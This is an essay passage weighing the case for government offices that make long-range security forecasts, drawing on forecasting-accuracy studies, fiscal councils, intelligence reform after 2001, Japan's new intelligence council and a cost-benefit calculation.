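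World politics should be harder to forecast than technology. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these could be checked in 2022. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries and groups would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea did so. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

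The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10 per cent for an event that does not happen scores 0.01. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

| Subject | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
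|---|---|---|
| Declaring nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than other forecasters, and better than a formula given the true frequency of such events in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, and accuracy on that subject fell about two and a half times faster with time. A nuclear weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can learn to read, whereas a border can change because a few leaders decide to start a war.

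The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and most spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions. The result also depends on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even so, the study shows that expert knowledge can improve 25-year forecasts on at least one subject that matters to a security council.

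The evidence is thinner for the disasters that worry John and MacAskill most. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a study in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one occurred. This is only weak evidence that they overestimated the risk, because if attacks were independent and averaged 2.75 per decade, about a quarter of decades would still have one or none.

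Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in particular risks and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. On the 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated how quickly AI would improve. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, the experts had given a 21.4 per cent chance to the result that occurred and the superforecasters 9.3 per cent, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

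Forecasters who predict well three years ahead may also not predict well thirty years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about predictions of human-level AI, citing an analysis of 95 such predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. An office that studies AI should therefore revise its estimates often and take the possibility of fast progress seriously, even when its best forecasters consider it unlikely.

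### Planning without a forecast

An office can be useful without predicting what will happen. Singapore's scenarios and the emergency annex that Congress ordered in 2022 are both meant to help officials prepare without first deciding which future is likely.

Patel's oil example partly supports this approach. In 1975 Congress authorised an oil stockpile, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, mainly to protect the country against another interruption like the Arab embargo of 1973. That purpose did not depend on oil running out. Presidents later released oil from the reserve during the Gulf War of 1991 and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The stockpile did not make heating unaffordable. A wrong forecast does more damage when a government bases a whole policy on it, as with the predictions of mass famine that Patel blames for forced sterilisation in India and China.

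Nobody can show that a scenario was wrong, so an office that writes only scenarios will find it hard to learn from its mistakes or show that its work is useful. The writers must also choose which futures to describe, and they can leave out the one that matters.

Expensive preparations also require some idea of how likely a danger is. Extra fuel for hospital generators is cheap and useful in many emergencies, but a vaccine factory or a new power grid is expensive and useful in only some of them. British officials prepared mainly for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. The reply to the forecasting objection therefore works best for inexpensive measures that help against many dangers.

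### What fiscal councils suggest about independence

John and MacAskill want their institutes to be independent because they expect independent analysis to be better. Nobody has tested this for security forecasts, but economists have tested it for budgets. Many countries have a fiscal council, a public body outside the finance ministry that writes or checks the forecasts behind the government's budget. Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010. Before then the chancellor was responsible for the official forecast, despite having an obvious interest in good news.

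Finance ministries tend to be too optimistic in their forecasts. In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel studied official budget forecasts from 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, by 0.2 per cent of national income for one year ahead and 1.5 per cent for three years ahead. The bias grew the further ahead the forecasts looked, which is a bad sign for ministries that forecast over decades. Frankel's favourite counterexample was Chile, where panels of independent experts estimate the long-run price of copper and the economy's underlying growth.

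In 2019 Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found that budget forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic in countries with a fiscal council, and that governments there complied better with their own budget rules. They called the evidence tentative. Governments that are already careful with money may be more willing to create a council, so the council may deserve only some of the credit for these results.

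The analogy between fiscal councils and offices for long-term security analysis is useful but limited. Finance ministries tend to err towards optimism, so an independent forecaster knows which bias to correct. Security assessments can err in either direction. An air force may exaggerate a rival's strength to protect its budget, while a president may play down a danger that would be expensive to address. A fiscal council also learns within a year or two whether its forecast was right, and readers can compare its record with the ministry's.

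Fiscal councils also have readers, such as bond investors, who can punish a government for withholding a forecast. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. Investors sold British government bonds, partly for that reason, and the chancellor lost his job within three weeks. Markets do not react when a White House fails to publish a five-year outlook on biological threats.

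Independence can be fragile. After Hungary's fiscal council criticised a new government's budget plans in 2010, the government took away the council's staff and most of its money. The evidence suggests that independence improves analysis, especially when someone can check the results, but doesn't protect the analysts.

### Zelikow's fifth wheel

Officials often object that a new office would duplicate the work of existing agencies. Several parts of the American government study China's armed forces, for example, and each could say that a long-term office was repeating its research.

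Some duplication in analysis is valuable, and a president who receives two conflicting studies can choose between them. The CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending might have received much less criticism if Marshall's office had not also worked on the question. Duplication does more harm when two offices try to coordinate the same departments, because a department cannot follow two conflicting plans.

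*Statement of Philip Zelikow* (2004), testimony to a Senate committee by the executive director of the commission on the attacks of September 2001, gives an example of what happens when nobody coordinates. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The director of the CIA heard about it in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" and made sure his staff were helping the FBI. He did not raise it with the president or the head of the FBI because, he told the commission, it was the FBI's case. Nobody at the White House learned of the arrest until after the attacks.

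The commission wanted a national intelligence director and a counterterrorism centre in the Executive Office of the President, close to the president and the NSC. Zelikow discussed the alternative of creating a separate agency for them. With no existing institution behind it, such an agency would need powers at least as strong as those the commission proposed, or it would become a "bureaucratic 'fifth wheel' that would make the present situation even worse". In *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004*, Zelikow later described the basic questions as how much central authority the government needed and where to put it.

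Congress created the Director of National Intelligence with weaker powers than the commission wanted. In *Intelligence Community*, a chapter of the conservative policy programme Project 2025, Carmack argues that the Director's office became the fifth wheel Zelikow had warned about. Robert Gates said he turned down the job of first director because the post had "no troops" and little new power over budgets, hiring and firing. Carmack wrote to advise a future conservative president, and the chapter includes complaints about "woke" culture alongside its argument about powers. But Carmack also acknowledges that coordination has improved significantly since 2001, and recommends giving the Director more authority, a different remedy from the deep cuts of 2025 and 2026.

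Zelikow's warning applies strongly to an office that has to coordinate departments, such as the White House pandemic office, whose director can advise a department but not compel it. It applies less to an office that only analyses. Marshall needed no power over the Navy's budget because the secretary of defence could use his findings.

Staffing is a problem for both kinds of office. Zelikow complained that the government's existing centre for terrorist threats had to make do with the analysts other agencies could spare. A long-term office that borrows its staff is likely to have the same problem, since agencies seldom lend their best people for work that may not help them for 20 years.

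### Two secretariats in Tokyo

A new office can also become a rival to the national security adviser. If its head reports directly to the president or prime minister, the adviser has a reason to keep its papers off the council's agenda. If its head reports to the adviser, the adviser can pull its staff into the next crisis, as happened to Obama's planners.

Japan will soon be a test case for a version of this problem. In 2026 its parliament passed a law to create a national intelligence council, which the prime minister will chair and nine other ministers will attend. An existing intelligence office in the cabinet's staff becomes the council's secretariat, with the same rank as the National Security Secretariat, which has served Japan's National Security Council since 2014. The new secretariat is to bring together intelligence from the police, the foreign and defence ministries, and other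 agencies that have often failed to share it.

According to *Japan Moves to Centralize Intelligence amid Mounting Strategic Challenges*, some administration officials worry that the security and intelligence secretariats will have equal rank. Both will be able to ask ministries for information, which could blur the chain of command. For example, if China restricted exports of a metal that Japanese factories need, the security secretariat might ask the economy ministry how long companies' stocks would last so that it could prepare options for ministers. The intelligence secretariat might ask about the same companies because it suspected that foreign agents were involved. If the ministry had only one small team that could answer, neither secretariat could tell the other to wait.

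The new secretariat will deal with intelligence in general, so it is not an office for long-term analysis. But a foresight office with equal rank and the same right to demand information would cause the same confusion. A government could reduce this confusion by deciding in advance which body takes priority in an emergency, or by giving the long-term office access to information ministries have already sent to the council's staff.

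Equal rank also has an advantage, since an intelligence chief who works under the security adviser may find it hard to report that the adviser's policy is failing. Governments have to weigh the freedom to report such failures against the confusion that equal rank can cause. Lower rank is probably better if the head of the office can send papers to the prime minister without the adviser's permission. The head of a small analytical office doesn't need to command ministries.

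### Unelected and mostly secret

Voters do not choose the staff of a long-term office, and in security policy they can rarely read its work. In *Summary*, a digest of John and MacAskill's essay, Harris notes that research institutes produce good information but "lack legitimacy". John and MacAskill propose a citizens' assembly partly for this reason. Between 50 and 250 randomly chosen people would serve for about two years, call on experts and advise the government. Politicians who ignored this representative group would risk their reputations. But its members would need security clearances to discuss a council's secret papers, and their terms would end at about the time they came to understand the subject.

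The safeguards that protect analysts from elections also make them less accountable to voters, which matters if their work takes a political side. John and MacAskill call it a bias when politicians rely on what worked in the recent past and feel confident that they can control risks. Patel replies that many reasonable people hold this view as a political philosophy, since societies have often solved problems that experts thought would ruin them. An office that treated such optimism as a mistake to correct would be taking a side in a political argument.

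Defenders of a dedicated office usually argue that it only advises and that elected leaders decide. John and MacAskill limit their immediate proposals to advisory influence partly because stronger bodies have not lasted. Israel's commissioner for future generations existed from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary's from 2008 to 2012. They conclude that bodies with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government.

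This defence is fairly strong for an office that publishes its reports. It is weaker for secret advice, which can shape a decision without opponents being able to answer it. The objection also applies to the rest of a council's staff, who are unelected and work in private too, so it is a better argument for oversight than against having a long-term office. Legislators with clearances could read the office's papers and question its head. Japan has no parliamentary committee dedicated to overseeing intelligence. The Diet attached a resolution to the new law asking the government to report to it properly, but the government has shown little enthusiasm for such safeguards.

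### The price of two in a million

Supporters often point out that long-term offices cost little. Suppose an office costs $20 million a year, about as much as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and works to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The office breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by two in a million ($20 million divided by $10 trillion). If that probability were 1 per cent, the office would have to reduce it to 0.9998 per cent.

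The calculation shows that the office costs little compared with the possible loss, but not that it would reduce the probability of that loss at all. It uses only the cost of the office and the size of the disaster, so it would give the same answer for an office staffed by people with no relevant expertise. Nobody could check the result afterwards, because a change of two in a million is far too small to detect in a country's history.

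To judge the office's effectiveness, one has to estimate each step between its analysis and a safer country. Suppose again that the yearly risk is 1 per cent. The staff have a 10 per cent chance of finding a weakness that nobody else has noticed, there is a 10 per cent chance that officials will act on the finding, and the repair removes 2 per cent of the risk. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02 gives 0.000002, the break-even figure. The numbers are invented, but because the steps are multiplied, the office is worth nothing if officials never act, however good its analysis is. Doubling the chance that they act would be worth as much as doubling the chance of finding the weakness.

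If the repair means spending $1 billion a year on stockpiles or stronger power lines, the total cost becomes $1.02 billion. To justify that, the yearly probability of the catastrophe has to fall by about one in 10,000, which is 51 times the reduction needed to justify the office alone. If the catastrophe had less than a one in 10,000 chance each year, the spending would not pay for itself even if it removed the danger entirely. An office can therefore justify its own small budget without a good forecast, but it will often need one to justify the measures it recommends.
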